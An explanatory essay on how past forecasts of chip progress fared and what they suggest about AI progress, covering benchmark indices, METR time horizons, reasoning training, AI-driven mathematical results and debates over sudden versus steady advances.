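The forecast of thousands of cores was more accurate for GPUs. In 2009, Berkeley Lab expected chips with more than 2,000 cores within three years. AMD's Radeon HD 7970, a graphics card released in January 2012, had 2,048 arithmetic units. These are much simpler than ordinary cores, but the lab had counted the 128 similar units in Nvidia's G80 GPU as cores. It also expected conventional chips to have 8 to 32 cores in 2011, and AMD was selling a 16-core server chip by the end of that year.

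John Shalf later told Berkeley Lab that the 2006 report, which he co-wrote, had predicted that parallel computing would become ubiquitous because clock speeds had stopped rising exponentially. That broad prediction was correct, but it was a mistake to expect ordinary processors to follow the same path as chips built for highly parallel work.

Patterson warned that if software could not use 32 or 64 cores, people would replace computers only when they wore out, and the industry would stop growing. This happened to some extent, as people began keeping their PCs for longer.

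### What the extra computing would be for

Patterson's group knew that more cores needed new uses. Patterson asked on one slide, "Who needs 100 cores to run M/S Word?" The group planned to work on health monitoring, image search, music and hearing, speech, and faster web browsers. The researchers looked for common types of computation in six fields, including machine learning, databases, games and scientific computing.

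Gelsinger had made similar predictions in 2001. He expected speech recognition, language processing and computer vision to become widespread that decade and to require enormous amounts of computing. He also pointed out that these tasks contain a lot of parallel work, which special-purpose hardware could do with less power.

Both lists were accurate about the tasks but gave little idea of the method that would dominate them. Google designed its first TPU with neural-network speech recognition in mind, and the same kind of hardware was then used for image recognition and language models. Gelsinger was also early, because the great improvements in speech recognition and vision came in the 2010s, when researchers trained large neural networks on GPUs that video games had made affordable.

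The missing method mattered for hardware forecasts. Someone who expected speech recognition to run as a small program on each phone would have predicted much less demand for accelerators than someone who expected companies to train huge networks in data centers.

### The outlook in 2011

The National Research Council's 2011 report was more pessimistic about the whole industry, warning that the source of 40 years of growth was "in considerable danger," with consequences for the economy, the military and research. It also identified an opportunity, because computers had become so common that companies could afford to make more varied designs, and the need to save power would probably lead to many specialized processors.

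The prediction about specialized processors was correct, and so was the concern about single cores, whose progress slowed again after 2011. The broader warning was too pessimistic about parallel work, because Linpack performance per socket kept growing at its old rate until at least 2014.

Like Gelsinger, the National Research Council expected faster computers to improve speech technology, and gave voice control in cars as an example. Its report also cited image, signal and graphics processing as mass-market work with obvious parallelism. Such work suits GPUs, but these examples did not suggest that training AI models would become a major reason to buy them.

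According to KubeDojo, Borkar and Andrew Chien wrote in 2011 that designers had gone back from the Pentium 4's deep pipeline to a shallower one. This was true of the first chips after the change, but deep pipelines later returned.

### A more recent set of forecasts

Forecasts of the next limits on chips have been unstable too. The 2015 edition of the industry roadmap put the end of transistor shrinking in 2021, a decade earlier than the 2013 edition had.

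In 2021, one independent writer argued against the common view that chip progress was nearly over. Transistor density had doubled about every 2.5 years for half a century, and the industry roadmap still projected that transistors would shrink substantially until about 2028. The writer expected AI hardware to benefit, and thought that if shrinking stopped, developers could stack circuits in layers or spend more on chips.

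Four years later, the same writer assessed these forecasts. Spending had grown as predicted, and the performance of AI chips had risen so fast that the contribution of smaller transistors was hard to isolate. But density was below its trend. The 3-nanometer generation of 2023 had made the densest chips only about 35 percent denser, and the memory cells used for cache had almost stopped shrinking. One of the roadmap's targets for wire spacing had also slipped from 2028 to 2033.

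The forecasts for main memory were wrong. In 2021 the writer considered the standard type, DRAM, a serious obstacle because it was expensive and had nearly stopped improving. But many new kinds of memory were in development, so it seemed likely that at least one would solve the problem. By 2025 there was little news of most of them. Meanwhile, DRAM had improved slightly faster than expected, at about twofold per decade, and manufacturers had firmer plans for building it in three dimensions.

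The writer concluded that having ten possible solutions had helped less than expected, because new technologies of this kind very rarely succeed. If each of ten independent candidates has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent, but if each has a 2 percent chance, it is 18 percent. The candidates may also share difficulties, such as high manufacturing costs, which would lower the chance further. In this case, a modified version of the existing technology had better prospects than any of its proposed replacements.

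## Measurements of AI progress since pretraining gains were said to slow

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large language model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The same month Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and an early believer in scaling, told Reuters that the results of larger pretraining runs had plateaued. In December he said at a conference that this was because computing power keeps growing but there is only one internet to take training text from.

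OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The essay *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* lists it as a sign of diminishing returns, because it underwhelmed people despite using nearly ten times as much computation as GPT-4. The essay's other example is xAI's Grok 3, which also disappointed after a large increase in computation.

GPT-5 followed in August 2025. According to the news site Transformer, Epoch AI estimates that it used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before, and GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations to continue that pattern.

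### Weaker returns, missing chips or a cheaper alternative

Pretraining has always had diminishing returns in one sense. Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to training runs of different sizes, predict that each tenfold increase in computation reduces a model's prediction error by a similar percentage, so each further reduction takes ten times as much computation as the last. The claim of a slowdown is that new models improved even less than scaling laws predict.

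GPT-4.5 did not clearly fall short on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI gives it a score of 137.6, which is 11 points above the original GPT-4 and 2 points above the trend line for models without reasoning training. But it looked weak compared with reasoning models. OpenAI's o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released three days before GPT-4.5, scored 141.8.

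These scores can't show how much the extra computation contributed, because developers also improved their methods in the two years after GPT-4. One reader replied to *How to Update* that GPT-4.5 probably used only about three times as much computation as the newer models people compared it with. The reader found this threefold difference unconvincing as evidence of what to expect from the data centers planned for 2028 to 2030, which would allow 120 to 250 times as much computation as GPT-4.5.

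According to the same reply, pretraining GPT-4.5 took 100 to 200 times as much computation as pretraining Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Yet Kimi K2 scored 140.6 on the ECI five months after GPT-4.5, so better methods had more than made up for the difference. Some of those methods were applied after pretraining, so the comparison is weak evidence about pretraining alone.

The evidence for a shortage of chips is more direct. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them, and probably closer to half the total, for three months. OpenAI also needed GPUs to serve users and run experiments. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s, and at that rate a hundredfold increase takes about three years. The next hundredfold increase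 after GPT-4 was therefore due in 2026, but Josh You did not expect a run of 10^27 operations until 2027.

For a while, reasoning training also gave developers gains similar to those from more pretraining, at a small fraction of the cost. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that reasoning still offered "a lot of low-hanging fruit" and that pretraining was on hold until the returns from reasoning fell to the level of those from pretraining.

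Supply and price therefore explain most of the pause in pretraining. Returns may have weakened as well, but GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 are poor tests of this because neither was a full hundredfold step and both came out just as reasoning models raised people's expectations.

Evidence from 2026 is thin. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists pretraining first among the company's "big bets," along with reinforcement learning and alignment. The model scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. OpenAI evidently kept investing in pretraining, but it did not separate its effect from those of the other two, so the launch can't show whether pretraining is again producing the gains it once did.

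### How reasoning training and inference compute add capability

In reasoning training, a pretrained model writes many attempts at a problem whose answer a computer can check. The training program rewards the attempts that reach the correct answer and adjusts the model to make similar reasoning steps more likely. This works best in mathematics and programming, where checking is automatic.

Inference compute adds to this because a longer chain of steps gives the model room to break up a problem, test an idea and correct mistakes. Developers can also run many attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is

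1 − (1 − p)^n

With a 1 percent chance per attempt, 100 attempts give a 63 percent chance of at least one success. This helps only if something, such as a program that checks proofs, can pick out the correct answer.

Two pairs of models show roughly how much reasoning raises scores when the pretrained model stays the same. The Chinese company DeepSeek built its reasoning model R1 from the same pretrained model as DeepSeek-V3. On the ECI, V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025, a gain of 6.6 points. In July 2025 Alibaba released two versions of a Qwen3 model together, and the one trained to reason at length scored 5.7 points higher than the other. Before reasoning models, the ECI record rose by about 6 points a year, so each gain equaled about a year of earlier progress.

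The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) how much compute further gains of this kind would take, using graphs that OpenAI had published with o1. In these graphs, accuracy on a mathematics exam rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute. Raising accuracy from 20 to 80 percent took about 100 times as much inference compute. The line for reasoning training was half as steep, so the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much training compute.

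Ord estimated that developers had already increased reasoning training about a millionfold. They could afford this because it started as a tiny part of the total, so the increase at most doubled the cost of training a model. Another millionfold increase would multiply that cost by about a million. He concluded that most further gains from computation would have to come from inference, which costs money every time the model is used.

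The arithmetic about cost is hard to dispute, and Epoch AI's researchers also thought in 2025 that spending on later training could not keep growing at its rate at the time for much more than a year. The slopes are weaker evidence because they were measured for one early model on one exam with a fixed training method, while developers keep finding better problems, checks and algorithms.

The record ECI score rose by about 15 points a year from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5 in August 2025, and at the same rate from GPT-5 to June 2026, without the slowdown that Ord's argument might suggest. Cheaper models improved quickly too. Gemini 3.7 Flash, from Google's less expensive line, scored 157.1 in August 2026, 4 points more than Google's top model had scored nine months before. That is difficult to explain if progress came only from spending more on each answer.

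METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic in October 2026 and found no clear bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data over the next 12 months, according to a summary by the website Globaia. Outsiders cannot check much of this finding because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A single benchmark is of little use for following progress over several years, because models usually reach the top of it within one to three years. The ECI gets around this by linking benchmarks through models that took more than one of them, much as researchers chain together the versions of SPEC's processor suite. It gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a, chosen so that this formula fits the observed scores as closely as possible:

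expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent on it. The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Of two small versions of GPT-5, the one rated 138.8 on the scale scored 8 percent on FrontierMath, and the one rated 142.0 scored 19 percent. If both lie on the benchmark's curve, going from 10 to 90 percent on FrontierMath takes a gain of about 14 points on the scale.

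The table lists selected models that held the record when they came out, from Epoch AI's data of September 1, 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Fixed |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Fixed |
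| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |

Epoch AI fitted one straight line to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) scores of the best models without reasoning training and another to those of the best reasoning models. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. On September 12, 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, the second line was 4.7 points above the first, which is about nine months of progress at the old rate. By this reading, the best models' scores jumped when reasoning models arrived and then rose faster.

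The jump is less certain than the slope change. The two lines cross in about February 2024 when extended backward, so a single line that bends around then, with no jump, describes much of the same rise. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the bend in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model, and found that growth was 90 percent faster after the bend.

The individual scores suggest why. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year, far longer than any later model. The record hardly moved over that year. The best score among models without reasoning training then rose 11 points between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and GPT-4.5 a year later. The 6-point average therefore combines a flat year with a fast one. Reasoning models sped up progress by only about a quarter compared with the fast year alone.

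GPT-4's interval is wide, so the flat year may be partly measurement error. But the early acceleration also fits companies' growing use of reinforcement learning and inference compute over the same months, which is why Epoch AI warns that the division between reasoning and other models isn't clean. Some of the apparent effect of reasoning models probably began in models that weren't called reasoning models.

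The arrival of reasoning models was not the largest single step either. On release day, o1-mini beat the previous record by 6.6 points. GPT-4 had beaten GPT-3.5 by 7.2 points in an earlier version of the index.

No model released between June 9 and mid-August 2026 beat Claude Fable 5. By early September the trend line had reached 165, nearly 3 points above Fable 5's record score. That gap is within the normal scatter, and the data do not include GPT-6 Astra.

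### METR's time horizons

METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can do. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then has models attempt the same tasks. For each model it fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as the human time t increases:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

The time horizon h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and β measures how sharply its success rate drops as tasks get longer. If β is 1, a model with a ten-hour horizon should complete 91 percent of one-hour tasks and 9 percent of hundred-hour tasks. A ten-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works for ten hours or that it reliably completes ten-hour tasks.

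METR originally estimated that horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. In early 2026 it replaced flawed tasks and added longer ones. In the revised series, horizons have grown about tenfold a year since 2024, a doubling time of less than four months.

The latest horizons are hard to measure because few tasks are long enough to make the best models fail. In February 2026 METR first estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 6 to 98 hours. At tenfold growth a year, that interval spans more than a year of progress. Horizon lengths also depend on the tasks used. Horizons calculated from WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, were almost four times as long as METR's in early 2026, although they grew at a similar rate.

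Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the shape of both series, along with an index of mathematics benchmarks and one based on WeirdML. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the early part of each series and checked how well each curve predicted the results of later models. These included a single straight line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and curves that accelerate without limit.

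Separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions overall for the ECI, the mathematics index and the logarithm of METR's horizons. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. For any one measure, though, some accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so a gradual speedup with no break remains possible.

WeirdML showed no acceleration. It allows a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused on training models for these conditions. It also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break in the trend hard to detect. The three measures that did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, the subjects in which reasoning training works best. Epoch AI cautions that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as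 much.

METR's series thus has the same ambiguity as the ECI. Growth clearly sped up, by 40 percent from October 2024 in Epoch AI's earlier analysis and by more in the revised data. Whether the series also jumped depends on which curve an analyst chooses.

### Solved problems and other outcomes

Mathematics advanced faster in the second half of 2026 than either index would suggest. djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four.

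That half year of progress would have taken at least 34 years at the old rate. This pace can't continue for long on this list, because the remaining problems would run out in about a year.

The results also came unevenly. On October 6, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. Only 21 percent were counterexamples, so the model was mostly finding general proofs.

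One of the papers concerned the Riemann hypothesis, which says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function all have a real part of 1/2. Mathematicians had never been able to prove that these real parts all stay at least some fixed distance below 1, the upper limit of their possible range. OpenAI's model proved that none of them exceeds 7/8. On November 20, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the full hypothesis, working with internal Claude models. djbinder recalls that the news in mid-2025 had been that AI matched the world's best high-school students.

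Outcomes in other fields differed greatly. In an August note, *Q* (2026), METR looked for changes in the rate of discovery, whether or not AI was credited. The sharpest change was in software vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers can exploit. The last column of the table scales the part-year count for 2026 up to a full year.

| Vulnerabilities disclosed in | All of 2025 | 2026 so far | Annual rate compared with 2025 |
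|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 (to August 5) | 11 times |
| cURL | 9 | 36 (to June 24) | 8 times |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (to August 4) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (to August 11) | 2.5 times |

These counts exaggerate the practical change. Growth was generally slower among the more serious flaws, and the number of flaws that attackers were known to have used grew much more slowly than the number disclosed.

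METR found no clear acceleration in records for making algorithms faster. The chess program Stockfish, tested on fixed hardware, kept gaining about 50 rating points a year. Gurobi, a widely used commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, became 13 percent faster in its 2024 release and less than 1 percent faster in 2025. AI cut the record time for training a small image-recognition network by about 23 percent, but people had made improvements as large before.

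METR was puzzled by this, because researchers had reported easy successes with AI on problems of the same kind. It suggested that people may have spent far more on searching for vulnerabilities than on these records, that AI companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, or that current models may suit some tasks better than others.

### Why a smooth index can go with abrupt results

A model that improves steadily also gains marks steadily on an exam, because the exam has both easy and hard questions. Mathematicians have already solved the easy problems and removed them from lists of open problems, so even the easiest ones left are at about the limit of human ability. A model can therefore improve for years without solving any of them, then become able to solve many at nearly the same time.

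Suppose the difficulty of famous open problems follows a bell curve on the ECI scale, centered on 175 with a standard deviation of 5. These numbers are invented, but the growth rate of 14 points a year is real. A model at 151 could solve practically none of the problems. A year later, a model at 165 could solve 2 percent, and after another year with the same 14-point gain, a model at 179 could solve almost 80 percent.

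Low costs also make the change more sudden. A mathematician may spend years on one famous problem, so people can attempt only a few at a time. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000. Each result took around three hours of computation on average, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. Even if every attempt cost that much, the total would have been between $400,000 and $4 million. Only 9 percent of the attempts succeeded, but that produced 372 results, which OpenAI published on one day. The date of the spike therefore depends partly on when OpenAI chose to publish, as well as on when the model became able to do the work.

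Part of the contrast comes from the index, which covers released models that Epoch AI has tested, while Alpöge used internal ones. The index also depends on benchmarks on which the best models already score close to the maximum. GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest FrontierMath problems, so a better model could score only slightly higher. Because the index's scale has no natural unit, a straight line on it doesn't mean that each year's gain is equally useful. The step from 150 to 160 may matter far more to a mathematician than the step from 130 to 140.

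Records for faster algorithms have no such backlog, since each new record starts from the last one, and this may be why most of them stayed smooth. The exponent of matrix multiplication, which describes how the work grows with the size of the matrices, is an exception. In August METR listed it among the series with no acceleration. The record is an upper limit, the lowest value that anyone has proved achievable. Six improvements after 2010 had lowered it by a total of 0.0024, to 2.3713. In October OpenAI published a faster method that lowered it to 2.25, a step about 50 times as large as the previous six together. Andreas Maier reported in November that OpenAI had added a separate proof that month that no method can go below 2.25.

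## Arguments from the chip record to AI, and their limits

Writers have used the history of chips to support conflicting forecasts for AI: steady progress, a sudden leap, and a long slowdown. Each rests on premises that can be at least partly checked against the chip record.

### Steady progress from combined methods

A month after the first reports that pretraining was slowing, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws*, compared the people announcing an end to AI scaling with computer enthusiasts in 2004. Anyone who measured processors by clock speed, they wrote, would think that computing had stood still ever since. In fact chipmakers had moved on to multicore designs and other methods. Patel and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected AI developers to do the same with reasoning training, inference compute and synthetic data (training examples that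 models generate). Their argument amounts to this:

1. When clock speeds stopped rising, other methods kept total computing performance growing.
2. Pretraining is one source of AI progress among several, as clock speed was for processors.
3. So AI should keep improving at about its old pace even if pretraining slows.

Other methods kept computing progress at its old rate for some kinds of work but not others. Linpack performance per processor socket grew by 45 percent a year both before and after 2008, but growth in single-thread performance fell by more than half, and growth in energy efficiency nearly halved. The argument therefore works only if AI progress resembles progress on programs that divide easily among many cores.

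Patel and colleagues cited companies' spending as evidence. Amazon was preparing 400,000 chips for Anthropic, costing about $6.5 billion, and Meta was planning a two-gigawatt data center. This spending shows what the companies believed, but companies can be wrong, as Intel was when it designed the Pentium 4 to go beyond 10 GHz. A forecast in the same article is better evidence. The best model at the time solved 2 percent of the FrontierMath problems, and Patel and colleagues reported that Anthropic could see a way to 80 percent in the medium term. In 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 98 percent on the hardest tier.

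They also say the methods depend on one another. By their account, Anthropic trained a large model called Claude 3.5 Opus but, instead of releasing it, used it to write training examples and judge answers for a cheaper model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Progress in pretraining thus made the later methods work better. Multicore chips depended on Moore's law in a similar way, because extra cores needed extra transistors. If pretraining stopped improving, the methods built on it might weaken some time later.

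The blogger Scott Alexander went further in 2026 with *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, an Astral Codex Ten post answering people who think language models can never become artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities. Alexander argues that AI companies have no reason to risk a new approach while adding computation to the current one still improves results. If that stops working, he expects "a few months of confusion" while they try ideas they already have, after which progress would resume from the same level and at the same rate.

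He also estimates how long the wait would be if nobody had yet found the successor. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something is likely to last about as long again as it has lasted so far. If the current approach is *a* years old, the chance of waiting more than *t* years for its successor is

a / (a + t)

The transformer, the neural-network design behind today's language models, was nine years old in 2026. The formula gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important invention within three years and an even chance within nine. It also gives a 25 percent chance that the wait will exceed 27 years, which Alexander does not mention. He thinks the formula is too pessimistic because the number of AI researchers is growing quickly and AI will increasingly help them.

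A pause can be as short as a few months only if the ideas companies already have include a working successor. The chip record partly supports the assumption that they do, since multicore chips and GPUs both existed before clock speeds stalled. But so did many parallel computers that failed, and even the successful designs took from five to 19 years to reach wide use. Single-core benchmark scores match Alexander's forecast most closely. They rose slowly for two years and then caught up in 2006 with a new trend, which was less than half as steep as the old one.

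### A method that differs in kind

Two AI safety researchers, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), debated in a long online exchange whether AI would advance in small steps. Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for the possibility of a jump:

1. In some systems, a small change in design greatly changes what the system can do.
2. Intelligence may work this way, because humans achieve vastly more than chimpanzees with only slightly different brains.
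3. So AI could suddenly become far more capable even if its components improved gradually.

His favorite comparison is a nuclear reactor, in which each generation of neutrons produces the next. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 new ones, the reaction dies out, and practically none are left after 10,000 generations. If they produce 1,001, a difference of only 0.2 percent, the original 1,000 neutrons become about 22 million over the same number of generations.

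The switch from faster clocks to more cores had no threshold like this. Yudkowsky cited Google's TPU as a significant jump over GPUs in a chip industry that otherwise progressed smoothly. Paul Christiano replied that TPUs were about as good as GPUs, or slightly worse. Both descriptions fit some of the record. The first TPU was far ahead of the GPU Google was using at the time, but Nvidia removed much of that advantage two years later by adding tensor cores.

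Christiano's main reply was that people see the combined output of the old and new methods. If the new method starts small but grows faster, growth in the total speeds up gradually as the new method catches up. The total would jump only if people left the new method unused until it was far ahead. He considers this unlikely when companies are spending heavily, because someone will profit from a slightly worse version first.

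He accepted that jumps occur when spending rises suddenly. DeepMind's AlphaGo program advanced quickly at the board game Go because a large laboratory had entered a field where individual programmers had been setting the records. He put even that jump at only a few years of progress.

*Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* argues that steady improvement is common because most technologies combine many inventions and still work, though less well, without some of them. The essay gives two kinds of exception. Few people were working on powered flight before the Wright brothers, so a small team could make several breakthroughs in quick succession. An atomic bomb doesn't explode until every necessary part is in place. Companies already spend enormous sums on AI, so the case for a jump depends mainly on AI having a threshold like the bomb's.

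Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the human cortex, the outer layer of the brain, uses a powerful learning method that researchers have yet to discover. He describes the cortex as a fairly uniform learning system made of about 100 million repeating units, and he does not think language models will ever match it. Once someone finds the method, he guesses, training a human-level AI from scratch might require only a single gaming GPU. He also guesses that it might take as little as 0 to 30 person-years of research to get from results that look irrelevant to an AI far better than people at nearly everything.

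An obvious objection is that someone would already have found such a valuable method. Byrnes concedes that such sudden breakthroughs are rare, but lists a few inventions that could have come much earlier, including wheels on suitcases. He also pointed out that a $1 million prize had not produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's models the following year, which weakens his example. It still shows that a solution can arrive suddenly after a long wait, but the models that helped find the proof came from the line of research Byrnes expects to fall short.

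The chip record provides little evidence about Byrnes's scenario. The accelerators that brought the largest jumps in performance were more specialized than the processors they replaced, and engineers understood the principles before building them. The method in Byrnes's scenario would be more general than the one it replaced and would depend on a principle that nobody yet knows.

One AI safety researcher replied to *Foom and Doom 1* that many of Christiano's arguments apply to any new method, including one unrelated to language models. The researcher saw a 3 percent chance that a small team with little computing power would go from unimpressive results to superhuman AI in under two weeks. They thought a smaller jump was more likely, and gave a 10 percent chance to a sudden advance worth at least two years of AI progress before AI can do all AI research by itself. These are personal judgments,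 but they show that someone can reject Byrnes's forecast and still take large jumps seriously.

Another skeptic of language models argued that inventors choose among separate designs and cannot always get from one to another by small improvements, citing the airplane, which nobody arrived at by modifying carriages. Critics pointed to a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which participants had cut the time 15-fold through 21 separate innovations, an average speed gain of 14 percent each. They added that transformers had also developed in stages, since researchers had introduced attention, their central mechanism, three years earlier.

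The skeptic then suggested how both sides could be right. A new technology usually starts out bad, people improve the prototypes, and buyers switch when it becomes slightly better than the old one. Performance can therefore rise smoothly even when the design changes completely. This is roughly what happened in supercomputing, where GPUs had a very different origin from ordinary processors but caused no visible jump in total performance.

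### Successors that deliver less

David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, uses the same industry as a warning. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, disputes the idea that AI systems will improve themselves at an accelerating rate until they are vastly more intelligent than people. His argument from research productivity has this form:

1. In most fields good ideas become harder to find, so equal progress takes more and more research.
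2. Chips followed this pattern, because the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014.
3. AI will probably follow it too, so rapid growth is unlikely to last.

He also gives examples from other fields. US regulators approved more than 40 new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s.

Moore's law continued despite the 18-fold fall in research productivity because the industry increased its research effort by about 7 percent a year throughout those 43 years. Lower productivity slows progress only when spending stops making up for it. The computation used to train leading AI models has been growing four- to fivefold a year. Developers can't sustain that rate indefinitely, and progress could slow considerably when it falls.

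A successor can also help with some tasks and not others. Extra cores did little for serial programs, and Hennessy thinks accelerators have already delivered most of their easy gains. Reasoning training works best where a computer can check the answer. Progress on broad measures of AI sped up after reasoning training arrived, which is evidence against a general slowdown so far, but progress did not speed up on every benchmark. The evidence for uneven progress is therefore stronger than the evidence for slower progress overall.

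### How often other technologies jump

Chips are only one example, so they can't show how common jumps are. The research group AI Impacts collected a larger sample in its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020), which covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, including bridges, explosives, books and chess programs.

The researchers measured each jump by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Suppose a quantity stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new invention now takes it to 800, it has made 100 years of progress at the old rate in five years, a 95-year jump. The survey counted jumps of at least ten years and called those of 100 years or more "large." The researchers also judged whether each jump clearly departed from the earlier trend.

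| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 100 years and clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps found | 88 | 39 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one (of 38) | 20 | 15 | 12 |

Ten events caused the 14 jumps in the last column, since one event can affect several trends. One was the first transatlantic telegraph cable, and another was the development of nuclear weapons, which put the energy released per unit weight of explosive about 7,000 years ahead of its trend.

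In the trends AI Impacts studied, each trend had only about a 0.1 percent chance per year of a clear jump worth 100 years of progress, or 2 percent over two decades. The group looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so the true frequency in technology is probably lower, and it calls its results a loose upper bound.

Because the survey measures sudden changes in years of growth, its thresholds would miss many that matter in a fast-moving field like AI. Ten years of growth at Linpack's 45 percent a year is a 41-fold gain, while ten years at the fourfold annual growth of AI training computation is a millionfold gain. Reasoning models may have put the Epoch Capabilities Index about nine months ahead of its trend, which is far too little to count.

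The same method gives mixed results for chips. The first TPU was less than ten years ahead of the trend if performance was growing by 45 percent a year, but well over ten years ahead if it was growing by 21 percent. If efficiency normally rises by 30 percent a year, the first custom Bitcoin chips were about 12 years ahead of the GPUs that miners had used, but only about six years ahead of the rewirable chips that miners had adopted in between. Leaving those intermediate chips out of the data would therefore double the measured jump.

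The survey found no ten-year jump in either of its two AI trends, which were the ratings of chess programs from 1984 to 2018 and the error rate in an image-recognition contest that the neural network AlexNet won in 2012. AlexNet is the more relevant example because it was a change of method, but the researchers had only two years of earlier contest results to compare it with.

Trends in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, had an average of 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for trends in other measures. Chips similarly made sudden gains on particular tasks while their overall performance improved more steadily.

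*Discontinuous progress in history*, a survey led by Grace (2020), notes that jumps in a trend often coincide with changes in its slope. Fifteen of the trends had a sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. For example, the highest temperature at which any known material could conduct electricity without resistance rose by 0.41 degrees Celsius a year before a new class of materials appeared in the 1980s, and by 5.7 degrees a year afterward.

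Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions, because a jump that reveals a new method's potential can also use it up. The Egyptian pyramids reached 146.5 meters within about a century, but then nobody built a taller structure for nearly 4,000 years.

One of Grace's examples shows how gradual improvement can produce a jump. Airplane speeds were rising faster than ocean liner speeds, but for years planes couldn't fly the roughly 1,600 miles needed to cross the Atlantic. The Wright brothers' 1903 plane could reach about 30 miles per hour, which liners averaged by 1909. If that plane could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only six years ahead of ships. Planes first crossed nonstop in 1919, and by then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liner.

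### A model with two sources of growth

The following model applies the same idea to any change of method. The old method improves by 40 percent a year until year 0, when it scores 100, and by 10 percent a year after that. The new method improves by 60 percent a year throughout. People use whichever available method scores higher, and the table shows that score.

| Year | New method catches up two years early | Catches up on time | Catches up four years late | Catches up on time, but nobody can use it until year 4 |
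|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 51 | 51 | 51 | 51 |
| 0 | 131 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 334 | 256 | 121 | 121 |
| 4 | 856 | 655 | 146 | 655 |
| 6 | 2,191 | 1,678 | 375 | 1,678 |

If the new method catches up early or on time, performance starts growing faster without ever stalling. If the new method is still poor when the old one fades, progress nearly stops for four years and then speeds up. Performance doesn't jump in that case, because people switch as soon as the two methods are equally good.

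The score jumps only in the last column, where something prevents people from using a new method that has already overtaken the old one. In year 4 the score is 4.5 times what the old method could have achieved, which equals 4.5 years of growth at the earlier rate of 40 percent a year, or almost 16 years at the recent rate of 10 percent. A stall before the jump therefore makes it look larger when measured in years.

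GPUs resembled the last column for some users. They had improved for years as graphics chips, but were difficult to program for anything else until Nvidia released CUDA. Multicore processors came closer to arriving on time for parallel programs. Serial programs gained little from either, so nothing fully replaced the old method for them as it faded.

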